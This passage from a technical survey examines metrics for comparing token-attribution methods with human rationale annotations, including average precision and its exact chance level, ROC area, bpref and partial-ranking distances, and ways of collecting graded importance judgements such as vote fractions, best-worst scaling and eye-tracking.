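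Mistakes near the top of the ranking lower AP the most. With "superb" still first, moving "acting" from second place to third lowers AP by 0.17, while moving it from eighth to ninth lowers it by 0.01. Heatmap users often want this emphasis on the top, but a single token that annotators wrongly left blank can lower AP a lot if it ranks near the top.

AP equals the area under a precision-recall curve drawn in steps. Some software joins the points with straight lines instead, and the result, usually reported as AUPRC, can differ noticeably from AP. One example is ferret, which gives 0.79 for the review.

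Joining the points of a precision-recall curve with straight lines also inflates the scores of attributions with ties. The standard curve starts at a recall of 0 and a precision of 1. If a method gives all nine tokens the same score, the only other point is at a recall of 1 and a precision of 2/9, and the area under the line between them is 0.61. A method that scores "superb" above zero and everything else at zero gets 0.81, which is higher than the 0.79 for the attribution that also ranks "acting" third. Computed in steps, the areas for the two methods with ties are 0.22 and 0.61.

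Such ties are common. LIME produces them when it caps the number of words, and ferret has an option that sets all negative scores to zero. Anyone comparing methods by AUPRC should find out which rule the software uses and how many tied scores each method produces.

### The chance level of average precision

A random ordering of the review would average an AP of 0.40, so 0.83 is less impressive than it sounds. Many researchers take the chance level to be the share of relevant items, which is 0.22 here. *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation* (Bestgen, 2015) shows that this share only approximates the chance level and is too low for short lists. When two of five items are relevant, the share is 0.40, but the average AP over the ten possible placements is 0.593.

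To derive the exact value, we write AP as a sum over all ranks $j$ from 1 to $n$, where each rank contributes its precision if it holds a marked token and zero otherwise.

1. In a random order, the token at rank $j$ is marked with probability $m/n$.
2. If it is marked, $m-1$ of the other $n-1$ tokens are marked too. The $j-1$ places above it therefore hold $(j-1)(m-1)/(n-1)$ marked tokens on average.
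3. The expected precision at that rank, given that it holds a marked token, is

$$\frac{1}{j}\left[1 + (j-1)\frac{m-1}{n-1}\right] = \frac{1}{j} + \left(1-\frac{1}{j}\right)\frac{m-1}{n-1}$$

4. Multiplying by $m/n$, adding up over all ranks and dividing by $m$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{AP}] = \frac{1}{n}\left[H + (n-H)\frac{m-1}{n-1}\right], \qquad H = 1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1n$$

*Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings* (Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk, 2025) proves a more general version for recommender systems, which show users only the first few items of a ranking. Setting its cut-off to $n$ gives the formula above. *On the Expected Average Precision of the Random Ranker* (Resta, 2012) had already given a closed-form expression for the complete ranking.

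For the review, $H = 2.829$, and the formula gives $(2.829 + 6.171/8)/9 = 0.40$. The other rows below use Bestgen's example, the e-SNLI averages, and a film review of ERASER's average length, marked at both the original and the exhaustive density.

| Text | Tokens | Marked | Share marked | Chance level of AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestgen's example | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| "The plot is thin ..." | 9 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
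| e-SNLI, average numbers | 21 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Film review, original marks | 774 | 58 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Film review, exhaustive marks | 774 | 148 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The e-SNLI text and the exhaustively marked review have the same share of marked tokens, but their chance levels are 0.30 and 0.20 respectively, because the top ranks count heavily in a short text. Bestgen found that the exact chance level differs from the share of relevant items by less than 0.01 once there are about 600 items. The correction is therefore unnecessary for long film reviews but still needed for most sentence-level datasets.

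Raw AP scores from texts of different lengths are not comparable. If a text's two marked tokens are ranked first and third, AP is 0.83 whether the text has five tokens or nine, though that result is less likely by chance with nine. Correcting for chance as Cohen's kappa does gives 0.72 for nine tokens and 0.59 for five.

Comparing scores between datasets also requires caution, because the random baseline differs. Brinner and Zarrieß report the area under the precision-recall curve for film reviews and for abstracts of invasion biology papers. A random baseline scored 0.316 on the reviews and 0.220 on the abstracts. Integrated Gradients scored 0.315 on the abstracts, which is clearly better than chance, but the same score on the reviews would have been no better than random.

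AUPRC has a different chance level from AP when straight lines join the points on the curve. *On the Null Distribution of the Precision and Recall Curve* derives the expected area for several ways of joining the points. With ferret's rule and no ties, the expected area is halfway between the chance level of AP and the share of marked tokens, so it is 0.31 for the review.

A single text is weak evidence even with the right baseline. Two marks can fall in 36 pairs of ranks, and two of those pairs give an AP of at least 0.83, so a random order has a 1 in 18 chance of scoring at least as well as this attribution. The standard deviation of AP across the 36 placements is 0.21. Over 500 texts like this one, the standard deviation of the mean would be about 0.01, small enough to separate most methods from chance. Manzhos and colleagues also derive a formula for the variance, which can be used when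 there are too many placements to list.

### The area under the ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve has a fixed chance level. Lower the cut-off one token at a time, and plot the share of marked tokens above it against the share of blanks above it. The area under this curve is the share of marked-blank pairs that the attribution orders correctly:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{m(n-m)}\sum_{a\in M}\;\sum_{b\notin M}\left(\mathbb{1}[\psi(a)>\psi(b)] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[\psi(a)=\psi(b)]\right)$$

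where $\psi$ is the attribution score and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the review, 13 of the 14 pairs are in the right order, so the area is 0.93. Doubling it and subtracting 1 gives 0.86, the value of Kendall's tau with tied pairs left out.

A random order scores 0.5 on average, regardless of the length of the text or the number of marks. A method that gives every token the same score also gets 0.5. For annotations with only two levels, this metric is the most direct measure of agreement with the comparisons the annotator implied.

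The area under the ROC curve is weak for long texts, where most of the pairs it counts come from the lower part of the ranking. If a method ranks the only marked word in a 774-token review 55th, the area is $1 - 54/773 = 0.93$, the same as in the running example, but a reader would have to get through 54 other words before reaching it. AP is $1/55$, or 0.02, against a chance level of 0.01 for that text. Both scores are better than chance, but only AP is low enough to show that the heatmap would be useless to a reader looking for the evidence. It seems sensible to report both for long documents.

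### What missing marks do to a score

All these metrics give misleading results when annotators leave tokens unmarked without rejecting them. For example, a method that ranks "acting" first and "superb" second has an AP of 1.0 if the annotator marked both words. If the annotator had stopped after marking "superb", which is enough to justify the label, the same ranking would score 0.5.

Missing marks can also change which method scores higher. Method A below ranks "acting" first and "superb" second, while Method B ranks "superb" first and "acting" last.

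| Metric | Both marked: A | Both marked: B | Only "superb" marked: A | Only "superb" marked: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 of the top two | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| AP | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| ROC area | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Method B missed half the evidence, but it scores higher than A on both AP and ROC area when only one token is marked. The gap is larger for AP because A ranks the unmarked "acting" first. A loses less ROC area because it misorders only one of the eight pairs of marked and unmarked tokens.

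If annotators chose at random which of the two words to mark, the errors would partly cancel over many texts. A would average an AP of 0.75 and B 0.56, so the better method would still score higher, but by a smaller margin. Annotators probably don't choose at random, though. If they prefer strong adjectives, for example, a method that ranks strong adjectives highly gets an advantage on every text, and a larger dataset makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

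Partial annotation can distort recall as well as precision, even though recall only concerns tokens that someone marked. A method that finds different, equally good evidence can have a recall of zero. DeYoung and colleagues accept that recall is a noisy indication of whether a method found all the evidence unless the marks are exhaustive. A score against incomplete marks can also be higher than the true score, as B's AP of 1.0 shows.

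### Leaving a group of tokens undecided

One remedy is to use a test that allows for the uncertainty. *Can I Trust the Explainer?* (Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2019) divides the tokens of a text into three groups: clearly relevant, irrelevant and undecided. Every clearly relevant token must rank above every irrelevant one, while undecided tokens can rank anywhere.

The groups come from a model, not from annotators. Camburu and colleagues used a two-part network trained to predict the ratings of beer reviews. The first part selects some of the tokens, and the second predicts the rating from those tokens alone. This almost guarantees that the other tokens are irrelevant, but the choice of tokens can itself carry information. For example, the first part might select "very" only when "good" follows it, and the second might then predict a high rating from "very" alone. So Camburu and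 colleagues fed the selected tokens back into the network and kept a review only if the network selected exactly the same tokens again.

Some selected tokens may still be irrelevant, because training rewarded the network for choosing unbroken phrases. A token counted as clearly relevant only if removing it changed the predicted rating by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other selected tokens went into the undecided group, since a word can matter in combination with another even if removing it alone has little effect.

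Three error measures follow from the groups:

- the share of texts in which an irrelevant token comes first;
- the share in which at least one irrelevant token outranks a clearly relevant one;
- the average number of irrelevant tokens above the lowest-ranked clearly relevant one.

Camburu and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP and L2X, a method that learns to select a fixed number of words. They trained separate networks for ratings of appearance, aroma and palate. The table gives the lowest and highest error rates of the three.

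| Method | Irrelevant token first | At least one pair in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 3–15% | 14–32% |
| SHAP | 3–5% | 9–17% |
| L2X | 7–13% | 29–32% |

These errors are harder to excuse than low agreement with people, because the network provably didn't use the tokens in question. But the test covers a selected minority of texts, since the two filters together removed 77% to 88% of the reviews, depending on the rating.

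One of the published averages must also be wrong. For palate, SHAP reportedly placed an average of 9.25 irrelevant tokens above a relevant one, with a standard deviation of 9.70. But only 9.2% of the palate reviews contained any such error, so those with an error would need to average about 100 misplaced tokens each, and the standard deviation would then be at least 29.

Camburu and colleagues raise a more basic objection to their own test. SHAP averages over versions of the text with words missing, so it may properly give credit to a word that the model didn't use on the full text. Their example is a model that returns 0.9 if a text contains "very good", otherwise 0.7 for "nice", otherwise 0.6 for "good". Given a text with both "nice" and "very good", it returns 0.9 because of "very good". SHAP nevertheless ranks "nice" above "very", since "nice" would have mattered in many of the shortened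 versions. The test counts this ranking as a mistake, although it follows correctly from SHAP's definition.

The three groups fit human annotations well. Marked tokens count as clearly relevant, rejected tokens as irrelevant, and unjudged tokens as undecided. The result would then measure plausibility, not faithfulness. If the annotator of the review rejected all seven unmarked tokens, the attribution passes the test for the first token but gets one pair in the wrong order, because it ranks the rejected "but" above the marked "acting". If nobody judged "but", the attribution makes no errors.

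The second measure is strict because one wrong pair fails the whole text, and longer texts have more pairs to get wrong. The share of wrong pairs is easier to compare across texts of different lengths.

### Distances between partial rankings

Ronald Fagin and colleagues approached the problem from databases, where sorting hotels by star rating, for example, leaves many of them tied. In *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties*, they sought a sound way to measure how far apart two such rankings are. *Computing Distances Between Partial Rankings* (Bansal and Fernández-Baca, 2008) describes two of the resulting distances and gives fast algorithms for them.

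Both use the counts from tau-b: $D$ discordant pairs, $T_h$ pairs tied only in the annotation and $T_m$ tied only in the method's scores. The Kendall distance with penalty $p$, a number from 0 to 1, is

$$K^{(p)} = D + p\,(T_h + T_m)$$

and the Hausdorff distance is

$$K_{\mathrm{Haus}} = D + \max(T_h, T_m)$$

For the review, $K^{(p)} = 1 + 22p$ and $K_{\mathrm{Haus}} = 23$. Setting $p = 0$ gives 1 discordant pair, as in the most favourable completion, $p = ½$ gives the average of 12, and $p = 1$ gives 23, as in the least favourable completion.

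The choice of $p$ doesn't affect which method without ties scores best, because all of them receive the same penalty of $22p$. It matters when a method has ties. With $p = ½$, as with tau-b, LIME limited to "superb" and "acting" scores much better than a method that orders the same 14 pairs correctly and also ranks the remaining words. LIME's distance is ½, and the other method's is 11.

A penalty for separating tied items makes sense for hotels with the same star rating, but not for words that an annotator left blank. For rationales, the sensible charge is nothing for pairs tied only in the annotation and a half for pairs tied only in the method's scores, since a method that cannot separate a marked token from a rejected one deserves half the credit. Dividing the total by the number of comparable pairs gives

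$$1 - \frac{D + \tfrac12 T_m}{m(n-m)}$$

which is the ROC area again.

The general distances become more useful with richer annotations. If annotators rank their three most important words and leave the rest unranked, they produce a top-k list. *Comparing Top k Lists* (2003) develops distances for such lists. *A New Correlation Coefficient for Comparing and Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings* (Escobedo, Yoo and Skolfield, 2018) generalises Kendall's tau to rankings with both ties and unknown preferences, so rejected tokens can be coded differently from unjudged ones. All of this work concerns rankings in general, and none of it appears to have become a standard test for token attributions.

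### bpref: ignoring what nobody judged

Search engines have a more extreme version of the same problem. Nobody can judge a million documents for every query, so test collections contain a few relevant documents, a larger number judged irrelevant, and a vast remainder that nobody has read. AP treats the remainder as irrelevant. Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, proposed a metric called bpref, which uses only the judged documents. In terms of tokens,

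$$\mathrm{bpref} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{a\in M}\left(1 - \frac{\min(b_a,\, m)}{m}\right)$$

where $b_a$ is the number of rejected tokens ranked above the marked token $a$. Each marked token starts with a full point and loses $1/m$ for each rejected token above it, until nothing is left.

If all seven blanks in the review are rejected, "superb" keeps its full point, "acting" loses half a point because "but" ranks above it, and bpref is 0.75. If "but" is unjudged, bpref is 1.0. AP is 0.83 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish a rejected token from an unjudged one.

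Buckley and Voorhees tested a variant of bpref on three collections from TREC, a series of evaluations in which many groups run their search systems on the same queries. They deleted more and more of the judgements at random and checked whether each metric still ranked the systems in the original order. They counted a Kendall's tau above 0.9 as essentially the same order. The bpref variant stayed above 0.9 until only a quarter of the judgements remained in one collection, and until half remained in the noisiest. MAP scores fell steadily as judgements were removed, and the order of the systems changed sooner than with the bpref variant. With all the judgements, the two metrics ordered the systems almost identically, with a tau of 0.90 to 0.94.

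The result doesn't automatically transfer to tokens. Bpref is valid if relevant and irrelevant documents at the same rank are equally likely to have been judged. Deleting judgements at random preserves this condition, but highlighting violates it, because every highlighted word has been judged and most unhighlighted words haven't. TREC pools the top results of many systems and has people judge every document in the pool. A similar approach would work for attributions, with annotators judging the top few tokens from every method under comparison. A new method that ranks other tokens highly would then need further judgements, a limitation Buckley and Voorhees acknowledge for novel search systems.

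Short texts bring problems that large collections don't have.

Texts with no rejected tokens have to be left out, because no marked token can lose any points and every attribution gets 1.0. If there are fewer rejected tokens than marked ones, the score can't reach zero. The corrected program in *bpref bug*, a notice from NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC, avoids this by dividing by the smaller of the two numbers.

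The chance level also varies. With $m$ marked tokens and $q$ rejected ones, where $q$ is at least $m$, a random order has an expected bpref of $(m+1)/(2(q+1))$. This is 0.19 for the review with seven rejected tokens, and 0.5 with two. The variant from the TREC experiments adds 10 to the $m$ in the denominator, to steady the score when a query has only one or two relevant documents. It does not help here, because even an attribution that ranked both of the review's marked tokens last would get 0.42.

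A simpler choice for tokens is the ROC area over judged tokens only. It uses the same information, counts every judged pair once and always has a chance level of 0.5. In the review, leaving out "but" reduces the 14 pairs to 12, all in the right order, so the score is 1.0. Buckley and Voorhees rejected simple counts of wrongly ranked documents because they depend on how many judged documents a query has. Dividing by the number of judged pairs removes most of that dependence, though a text with two pairs still gives a much noisier score than one with 200.

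With any of these metrics, ignoring unjudged tokens can hide a poor ranking. Suppose the annotator rejected "thin" and considered none of the other unmarked words. An attribution that ranked the six unjudged words first, then "superb", "acting" and "thin", would get a perfect score, although its top six includes "The" and both occurrences of "is". Papers should report the number of judged pairs beside the score, so that readers can see how little of the ranking it covers.

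### Which metrics fit which annotation

| What the annotation records | Metrics it supports | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| All the evidence, with blanks rejected | ROC area, AP, token F1, IoU | The chance level of AP for each text; the value of $k$ for F1 and IoU |
| All the evidence, marked as phrases | The same, plus span matching | Which span rule the software uses |
| Several sets of tokens, each enough for the label | Recall of the set that the top-k covers best | Texts with more sets are easier |
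| Enough evidence, with blanks unjudged | Recall in the top-k, as a rough indication | A low score may mean that the method found other evidence |
| Marked, rejected and unjudged tokens, stored separately | ROC area over judged tokens, bpref, share of texts with a wrong pair | The number of judged pairs; texts with no rejected tokens |
| Cues and attractors, where one cue must outrank every attractor | Pass rate | The chance level for each case |
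| Three or more levels of importance | Share of comparable pairs in the right order, distances between partial rankings | Whether a tie means "equal" or "no difference recorded" |
| A full ranking | Kendall's tau | Whether the order of unimportant tokens should count |

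## Collecting graded importance from people

Researchers can rank tokens more finely than one set of marks allows by asking more people, asking for finer-grained judgments, or recording something other than marks. These options differ widely in cost, and some measure something other than importance.

### Vote fractions

The cheapest option is to reuse annotations that often already exist. If several people marked the same text, each token can be scored by the fraction of annotators who marked it, instead of by majority vote. With three annotators, there are four possible scores (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1). Researchers call the result a soft rationale.

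Take a text of 21 tokens in which 14 have no votes, three have one, two have two and two have all three. Only pairs within a level are tied:

$$\binom{14}{2}+\binom{3}{2}+\binom{2}{2}+\binom{2}{2}=91+3+1+1=96$$

The fractions therefore order 114 of the 210 token pairs. A majority vote would mark the four tokens with at least two votes and order only 68 pairs.

The extra 46 pairs need no further annotation, but they are the weakest. In 42 of them, a token with one vote ranks above a token with none, so the order depends on a single person's mark. Small differences in votes are unreliable even when every annotator is careful. Suppose 70% of all readers would mark one word and 50% would mark another. Three annotators who decide independently will give the first word more votes about 54% of the time, the same number 28% of the time and fewer votes 17% of the time. Adding annotators reduces this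 noise and adds levels to the ranking, but each new annotator has to mark every text. Kamp and colleagues found few datasets in which several people had marked the same tokens, which limited their study to one task.

A vote fraction measures how many people marked a word, not how important each of them found it. If annotator $i$ sees importance $s_i(w)$ in word $w$ and marks everything above a personal threshold $t_i$, then with $a$ annotators the fraction is

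$$v(w)=\frac{1}{a}\,\#\{\,i : s_i(w)>t_i\,\}$$

The fraction of annotators who mark a word is a fair stand-in for its importance if they see roughly the same importance but differ in how readily they mark, because more important words then meet more annotators' thresholds for marking. In other cases, the fraction and the importance differ. In "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", all three annotators might find "acting" just worth marking, which gives it a fraction of 1. If one of them considers "but" the most important word in the review and the others never think about it, "but" gets 1/3. Repeated evidence causes a similar problem. If "superb" occurred three times and each annotator marked a different occurrence, each occurrence would get 1/3, although everyone agreed that the word was decisive.

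*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) ranks the tokens in e-SNLI by vote fraction and compares the top four with the top four from six attribution methods. The human choices had a mix of word classes close to that of the plain gradient, LIME and SHAP. Integrated Gradients and two related methods differed, with punctuation making up roughly 10% of their top four. The comparison uses only the top of the human ranking, where the votes are most reliable. Even there, if a text has only three clear favourites, the software picks the fourth token arbitrarily from those that are tied.

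### Direct ratings

*A Corpus for Modeling Word Importance in Spoken Dialogue Transcripts* (2018) uses numerical scores instead of marks. Annotators score every word by how much the other speaker's understanding would suffer without it. The scale runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which gives 21 levels. Scores below 0.3 are for the least important words, and scores of 0.6 or higher are for highly important ones.

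A scale this fine could give each word in a 21-token text a different rating. But annotators are rating each word's importance to the meaning of an utterance, and an attribution test needs ratings from a question that names the output. In the review, "plot" matters to the meaning because without it readers wouldn't know what was thin, but it does little to support the label "positive".

In *Human versus Machine Attention in Document Classification*, Pappas and Popescu-Belis (2016) told judges which output the text should explain, but collected ratings for sentences rather than tokens. Judges saw an audiobook review and the stars its writer had given for the story, the narrator's performance or the book overall. They then rated how much each sentence explained those stars, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "very well". The ratings cover 1,662 sentences in 100 reviews.

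In a pilot, three colleagues rated ten reviews, and their scores had an average correlation of 0.72. Pairs of colleagues agreed more on the narrator's performance, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.96, than on the overall rating, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.80. The main study used crowdworkers, with at least four reliable judges per question. The platform calculated a confidence value for each answer from the workers' responses and their record on test questions. Depending on the aspect, confidence averaged 57% to 63%, and only 4% to 12% of sentences reached 80%.

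The main difficulty is getting people to use the five levels consistently. The number of levels is less of a limitation, because the reviews average about 17 sentences, and ratings spread evenly over five levels would order 115 of the 136 sentence pairs in a review of that length. Comparing the ratings with token scores also requires combining the scores within each sentence, and adding them favours long sentences while averaging favours short ones.

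The same person can also rate the same item differently on different occasions. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017), workers rated the sentiment of single words and short phrases from −4 to 4, and rated 180 of the terms twice. Workers changed their answer in 37% of cases, by an average of 1.27 points. The inconsistency grew with the time between the two ratings, which ranged from minutes to days. Importance in a text is probably harder to rate than the sentiment of a word on its own.

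People also use rating scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 8. Averaging raw scores works if everyone rates every word of a text, but if different people rate different words, the words a generous rater scored will rank too high. It is then safer to compare words only within each person's ratings and combine the comparisons afterwards.

Context can also shift ratings. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) asked laypeople how important a word appeared in a heatmap, and found that the importance shown for adjacent words biased their answers. The participants were interpreting an explanation rather than judging the text themselves, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary annotation. The finding is still a good reason not to show annotators a heatmap while they rate.

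### Comparing words in pairs and fours

Asking people to compare two items avoids the question of what a rating of 7 means. In *VIP*, Mathialagan, Gallagher and Batra (2015) first asked workers to mark the important people in group photographs. Some workers selected everyone, others selected at most one person, and several commented that they had to redefine importance for each photo. The researchers then showed two faces at a time and asked which person was more important. They found these answers more consistent, but they give no agreement figure for the marking task, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

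Comparisons still have to become a ranking, and they may contradict one another. For 103 photos, Mathialagan and colleagues collected answers for every pair of faces. Because such judgements often form cycles, they used the Elo system, which comes from chess. All items start with the same rating $R$. When $a$ beats $b$, $a$ gains and $b$ loses

$$K\left(1-\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_b-R_a)/400}}\right)$$

points, where $K$ sets the size of the steps. An unexpected win therefore moves the ratings more than an expected one.

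Elo assigns ratings even when the answers have no consistent order. In the cycle from the majority-vote example, "superb" ranks above "acting", "acting" above "but", and "but" above "superb". With starting ratings of 1,000 and $K = 32$, processing the answers in that order puts "but" first with 1,000.8, "acting" second with 1,000.7 and "superb" last with 998.5. If the program starts with "acting" against "but" and ends with "superb" against "acting", "superb" comes first and "acting" last. Anyone who uses Elo should shuffle the answers many times and check whether the ranking changes.

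The other difficulty is the number of pairs, which grows with the square of the number of tokens. A perfectly consistent person would not need to see every pair. There are $n!$ possible orders, and in the worst case each question about a pair rules out at most half of the remaining orders, so a full ranking takes at least $\log_2(n!)$ questions, rounded up.

Best-worst scaling needs fewer questions because each one covers more items. Annotators usually see four items and choose the highest and the lowest. If they see "superb", "acting", "but" and "the", and choose "superb" as most important and "the" as least, they have settled five of the six pairs. Only "acting" against "but" stays open. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) applied the same method to whole tweets. An item's score is

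$$\frac{\text{times chosen as highest}-\text{times chosen as lowest}}{\text{times shown}}$$

In *Capturing Reliable Fine-Grained Sentiment Associations by Crowdsourcing and Best–Worst Scaling* (2017), Kiritchenko and Mohammad recommend 1.5 to 2 questions per item. The table applies that range to the nine-token review, a text of e-SNLI's average length and a film review of ERASER's average length.

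| Tokens | All pairs | Minimum pair questions for a consistent person | Best-worst questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 36 | 19 | 14–18 |
| 21 | 210 | 66 | 32–42 |
| 774 | 299,151 | about 6,300 | 1,161–1,548 |

These question counts are per annotator. Three people answering 42 questions each about a 21-token text would give 126 answers, whereas ordinary highlighting needs only three readings. For the film review, even 1,548 questions would show an annotator at most about 3% of the token pairs. The order of the remaining pairs would depend on scores from other comparisons.

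There is good evidence on how consistently people score words, but it concerns sentiment rather than importance. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had 3,207 words and phrases annotated with both best-worst scaling and the nine-point scale, using the same number of annotations for each method. They split the answers to each question into random halves and correlated the rankings from the two halves. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% of the annotations. The gap was much larger for positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", with correlations of 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

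Individual answers varied more than these correlations suggest. In the three sets of terms that Kiritchenko and Mohammad describe, 80% to 82% of responses matched the majority answer. The rankings were stable because each term appeared in eight questions with ten respondents each. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also found that two or three respondents per question gave nearly the same ranking as all ten, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Those correlations are somewhat inflated because the smaller groups were part of the ten.

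Neither experiment had annotators judge how important a word was in a text. A sentiment lexicon covers everything from strongly negative to strongly positive terms, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Most words in a sentence contribute little to the label, and their contributions differ little from one another. Best-worst scaling would probably produce less consistent scores for these words, and researchers should measure that consistency before using the scores as a reference for attributions.

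### Reading times

Eye-tracking gathers data on nearly all of a text without asking readers to judge its words. A camera records fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one place, and software adds up the fixation time for each word. *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) treats a longer fixation time as a sign that a word is more important in the sentence.

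Reading time is an imperfect measure of a word's importance, because readers look longer at words that take more effort to process. According to *Multilingual Language Models Predict Human Reading Behavior* (2021), fixation times depend on a word's length, frequency and predictability. Readers will look longer at a long, rare name even if it has nothing to do with the label. Position matters too, because someone looking for an answer may stop reading after finding it and spend little or no time on the later words.

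de Langis and Kang (2023), in *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles*, tried to separate these effects from attention to a particular quality, such as politeness. Twenty people read 90 short texts in blocks. Each block began with a description such as "reviews by critics who liked the film", but two of its ten texts did not fit. The idea is that a reader who expects praise will look longer at the words that express criticism. Other participants read the same text where it did fit, so the comparison holds the words and their positions constant. On average, only about four people read each text in the unexpected setting.

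Each participant received a $15 gift card for a session of up to an hour, or about 17 cents per reading, excluding the cost of the laboratory eye tracker and staff. Six more recruits could not take part because the tracker could not be calibrated to their eyes.

Readers can take in about 21 characters at one fixation, so they often skip short words. De Langis and Kang therefore grouped each stop word with the nearest content word in one area. The data covers the whole text, but it gives no ranking between "is" and "superb" if they share an area.

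De Langis and Kang compared gaze-based reading measures with the highlights of three annotators and with Integrated Gradients scores for BERT. For each source, they counted areas above the median score as salient. The gaze data had an intersection over union of 0.26 to 0.31 with the highlights and with the attribution scores. For all three together, it was 0.05 to 0.06. They interpret this as some overlap between largely distinct signals, but chance explains it just as well. Two random halves of a text share a quarter of its areas and together cover three quarters, so their intersection over union is 1/3. For three random halves, it is 1/7, or about 0.14. These chance levels would be lower if ties left fewer than half the areas above the median. Most correlations between the scores themselves were near zero, which also suggests little agreement.

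In one example, "Thank you for your kind comment", annotators highlighted "thank you", while readers spent more time on "your kind comment". People looking for politeness recognise "thank you" at once and don't need to dwell on it.

Gaze matches the marks better when readers are looking for something specific. In *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024) used gaze recordings from ordinary webcams. Participants saw a question and then looked for the answer in a paragraph; 126 read in English, 51 in Spanish and 19 in German. The reference was the answer itself, which averaged 1.6 to 2.9 tokens in paragraphs of 80 to 97 tokens.

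With reading times as the scores, the average ROC area was about 0.60 for English and Spanish and about 0.70 for German. The attribution method LRP reached 0.67 to 0.96, depending on the model and language. A method can therefore match the marked answer better than human gaze does. This happens because the models were producing the answer, while the readers had to look through other text to find it.

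Poor recordings explain part of the low result. On a subset of the English texts, more accurate recordings from 19 volunteers gave median ROC areas of 0.77 to 0.81. In a small controlled group, webcam accuracy averaged 54% for people without glasses and 20% for people with them. As expected, scores were also lower when the answer came later in the paragraph.

Brandl and colleagues then ranked five attribution methods by their agreement with gaze and, separately, with the marked answers. In 9 of 12 combinations of model and language, the two rankings correlated significantly, with coefficients from 0.52 to 0.97. A correlation of 0.52 across five methods would be far from significant, so the researchers probably pooled the three training runs of each model, which are not independent. First-layer attention tended to rank higher by agreement with gaze than by agreement with the marked answers.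 Webcam gaze may therefore be good enough to separate strong methods from weak ones, but the method it ranks first can differ from the one the marked answers rank first.

Mathialagan and colleagues found a similar partial match between the importance rankings for their 103 photos and the number of fixations on each face, with a Kendall's tau of 0.53.

Evaluations that use gaze as a reference for text should also score a rule that ranks words by length and rarity. If an attribution method agrees with gaze no better than this rule does, its agreement may come from favouring long, rare words.

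### Sentiment scores for words and phrases

For sentiment tasks, researchers can reuse existing sentiment scores for words. Socher and colleagues' Stanford Sentiment Treebank (2013) splits film-review sentences into their grammatical parts and has a human score for each part, down to single words. Every word therefore has a score, as in an attribution. However, annotators saw each part without its sentence, so "thin" has the same score whether it describes a plot or a laptop.

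Sentiment strength also differs from importance. The word "but" has no sentiment of its own, although the review's overall sentiment depends on it. A negation can reverse a word's contribution. In the lexicon that Kiritchenko and Mohammad built from best-worst answers, "did not harm" is mildly positive, at 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. An attribution that gave "harm" a high positive score in that phrase would contradict a word-level reference, though it might describe the phrase correctly.

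Phrase scores allow a better comparison. Kiritchenko and Mohammad suggest testing whether an adjective matters by subtracting the noun's score from the score of the adjective and noun together. Doing this at each branch of the treebank would estimate what a word adds to its immediate surroundings. It would still miss effects from elsewhere in the sentence, and the treebank's ratings may be too noisy to show small differences. Kiritchenko and Mohammad list the treebank among the projects with about five or fewer annotations per item, where rating scales fell furthest behind best-worst scaling.

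### When annotators see no difference

All these methods can be made to produce a full ranking, but whether it means anything depends on how often people see a difference. In the photo study, workers had to choose one of two faces but could add that the two were about equally important. Mathialagan and colleagues classed 47% of the pairs as "almost same". Without that option, the interface would have recorded only a winner for each of these pairs.

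Kiritchenko and Mohammad estimated how far apart two terms must be before people agree on which is more positive. On a scale from −1 to 1, more than 90% of answers agreed once the difference reached 0.4, and agreement was reliably above chance from about 0.08. The lower threshold depends partly on the amount of data, because more answers make smaller preferences detectable. If the 3,207 terms in the ranking were spread evenly over the scale, neighbours would be only 0.0006 apart, too close for anyone to perceive the difference. The ranking as a whole still had a split-half correlation of 0.98, so high reliability for a ranking does not mean that the order of neighbouring items is real.

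Forcing a choice can still be useful, because people may have a slight preference that they would not report if "no difference" were available, and many forced answers can reveal it. But detecting a preference of 55 to 45 takes about 400 answers for a single pair, and three annotators choosing at random would all agree a quarter of the time. Such a split is also another vote fraction, so it shows that slightly more people prefer one word without showing that the word is slightly more important.

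A "no difference" button takes almost no effort to add, and it distinguishes a judged tie from a pair that nobody considered. Showing the words in random order also helps, because annotators who have no preference and pick the first option then don't all favour the same word.

Most pairs of words in a text are probably not worth asking annotators to compare. If people have marked four words in a 21-token text and rejected the rest, one best-worst question about the marked words ranks five of the six pairs among them. The 136 pairs of unmarked words are also unranked, but comparing them would take most of the annotators' time, and these are the differences annotators are least likely to see.

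## How cut-offs, word units and metrics change which method wins

Even with good annotations, comparing attribution methods requires several choices. Researchers must decide how to map a model's tokens to the words that people marked, which label to explain and, for some metrics, how many words each method may highlight. Any of these choices can change which method comes first, but papers often describe them in a line of an appendix.

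### From word pieces to words

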